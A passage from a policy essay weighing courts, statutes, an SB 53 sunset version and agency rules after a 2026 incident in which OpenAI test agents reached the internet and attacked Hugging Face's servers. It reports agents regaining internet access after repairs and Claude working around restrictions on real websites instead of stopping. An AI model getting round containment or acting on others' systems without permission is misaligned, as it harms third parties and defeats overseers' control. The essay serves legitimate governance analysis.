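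Control over releases would have done little here, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A bill that requires approval before release would not have covered that model either. The SAFE AI Act proposes putting government evaluators inside the company, and they might have seen the warning signs in May if OpenAI's staff had passed them on.

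The table shows how each instrument applies to the incident. A sunset clause has to be part of a law, so its column assumes a version of SB 53 with an expiry date.

| Question | Court rulings | Technology-neutral statute | SB 53 with a sunset clause | Agency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was a rule in force? | Negligence principles, but no settled rule for agents acting unasked | Yes: the CFAA, and California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Yes, but its reporting duty did not cover this test | No general rule on containing test agents |
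| Whom does it bind? | The parties, and other courts only after a published appeal | Everyone its words cover | Large AI developers | Companies that Congress lets the agency regulate |
| Who acted? | Negligence avoids the question by judging OpenAI's care | The CFAA leaves it open; a ban on causing unauthorized access points to OpenAI | No answer | Can avoid the question by putting duties on whoever runs the test |
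| How soon could it change conduct? | Days to months by interim order, years by final judgment | At once on paper, but only if companies obey or someone enforces it | From its start date; the deadline only forces a review | Days by emergency order, often three years or more by ordinary rule |
| How is an error corrected? | Appeal, a later case or a new statute | Amendment, or a new reading by the courts | Expiry, or renewal with changes | Suspension, a new rule or a court challenge |

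### How fast the companies changed

The companies moved faster than any of these. OpenAI began stopping the tests on July 19, the day of the alert. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that within a month it was rewriting its main safety document and adding monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* adds that it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. California sued almost four months after OpenAI's admission. At METR's current rate, agents' time horizons would have roughly doubled by then.

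Anthropic went further in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A regulator could hardly have ordered a simpler or broader fix, but Anthropic made it ten weeks after its first disclosure.

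The companies made voluntary changes quickly, but only after they understood what had happened. The first signs appeared in May, which gave OpenAI six weeks before the attack. It is also hard to say how voluntary the changes were, since more than a dozen attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents before it announced its new safeguards.

A company also has no obligation to keep such a promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED. Anthropic can restore internet access whenever it likes, and its decision never applied to anyone else.

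### A general duty, expiring rules and the courts

Each instrument in the table fails on at least one question, but they don't all fail on the same one. A legislature could therefore put a general duty in a statute, let an agency write detailed rules that expire, and leave compensation and unforeseen cases to the courts.

The general duty might read: "Anyone who runs software that can act on other people's computers must take reasonable care that it does not do so without permission." It would have applied to OpenAI in July regardless of what its agents were trying to achieve, and whether they were part of an internal test or a product. Unlike the stricter ban, it would not make a company liable for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented. It would be a civil counterpart to an offence that Mishcon de Reya raises as a possibility for British law, that of negligently or recklessly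 releasing a system that can cause real cyber harm.

The strongest objection to a duty of "reasonable care" is that it gives engineers very little guidance on, for example, how closely someone must watch 10,000 agents overnight. Courts took 35 years to settle one phrase in the CFAA, and "reasonable care" is vaguer. The duty also leaves open whose permission counts. That doesn't matter in the Hugging Face incident, where nobody had given permission, but it would leave the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity unresolved.

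The engineer could learn from agency rules how quickly someone must review an alert, when a test has to stop and whom the company must tell. The rules should specify results more than methods, because methods go out of date quickly. On July 8 OpenAI finished rebuilding the service that agents had been using to reach the internet, but agents regained access the same day, so a rule requiring that repair would have been obsolete almost immediately.

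An agency could also have a right of entry. METR's team was at OpenAI ten days after the alert, but by invitation and within limits that OpenAI helped set. California has subpoena powers, but Bonta says they have so far produced little beyond public information and redacted messages. An inspector with a legal right to the records could act as quickly as METR and as independently as California.

The expiry date is safer here than it was for the ban on hidden commissions, because the general duty remains if the detailed rules lapse. Companies therefore cannot escape regulation by blocking renewal. But ordinary rulemaking is too slow for rules that expire after two years. The agency would need a fast procedure like the one used for the November chip rule, and would face the same risk of political reversal.

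The courts' role is to get victims compensated and to deal with whatever the rules missed. An agency can fine OpenAI, but the fine doesn't normally pay for repairs to Hugging Face's servers. Courts can also hear claims about kinds of harm that no regulator has thought of, which is how California's case began.

This depends on somebody suing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company would not take legal action for now and asked for the law to change instead, according to eNCA. Even if someone sued, a negligence claim might fail, because courts in many states, including California, often refuse damages for purely financial losses between parties with no special relationship. If legislators want courts to handle such incidents, the statute should let victims recover those losses.

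### Where the layers collide

The most awkward conflict is over testing. OpenAI switched off its safety filters to measure accurately what its models could do, and regulators want the same information. An agency that demands realistic hacking tests pushes companies toward the conditions that led to the July attack. But if courts award damages after every escape, companies have a reason to test less, and one could be held liable for an escape during a test the agency required.

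The statute would therefore have to say how much weight courts should give to compliance with the agency's rules. Making compliance a complete defense would protect a careless company whenever the rule it followed was outdated. But if compliance counted for nothing, companies would bear the expense of following detailed rules without gaining any certainty about liability. In negligence cases, American courts usually take a middle position and treat compliance as evidence of care but not proof.

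A legislature could go a little further and presume that a company following the current rules took reasonable care, unless the victim shows that the company knew of a danger the rules did not cover. On the facts OpenAI has published, this presumption might not have protected OpenAI, because its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The presumption would end when the rules expired, so developers would have a reason to want them renewed, an incentive the commission ban lacked. Developers would also have a reason to lobby for weak rules.

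State and federal authorities can also conflict. If California wins, a judge in San Francisco could order OpenAI to keep its test agents off the internet while a federal evaluator asks for a test on a live network. Congress could settle this by letting federal rules override state court orders about testing but not state claims for damages. California would probably object, because it has sued and no federal agency has made a general rule.

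Complying with all of this would be expensive. A large developer would need one team for the agency's rules, another for inspections, and lawyers for everything else. OpenAI can probably afford that. Boone reports that it was already defending lawsuits from at least eight other states over ChatGPT when California filed this one. A ten-person company that sells a scheduling agent could not afford it. Such a company is unlikely to run tests with thousands of hacking agents at once, so limiting the detailed rules to companies that do would spare it most of the cost. But it would then have only the words "reasonable care" to guide it, and no rulebook to show an insurer.
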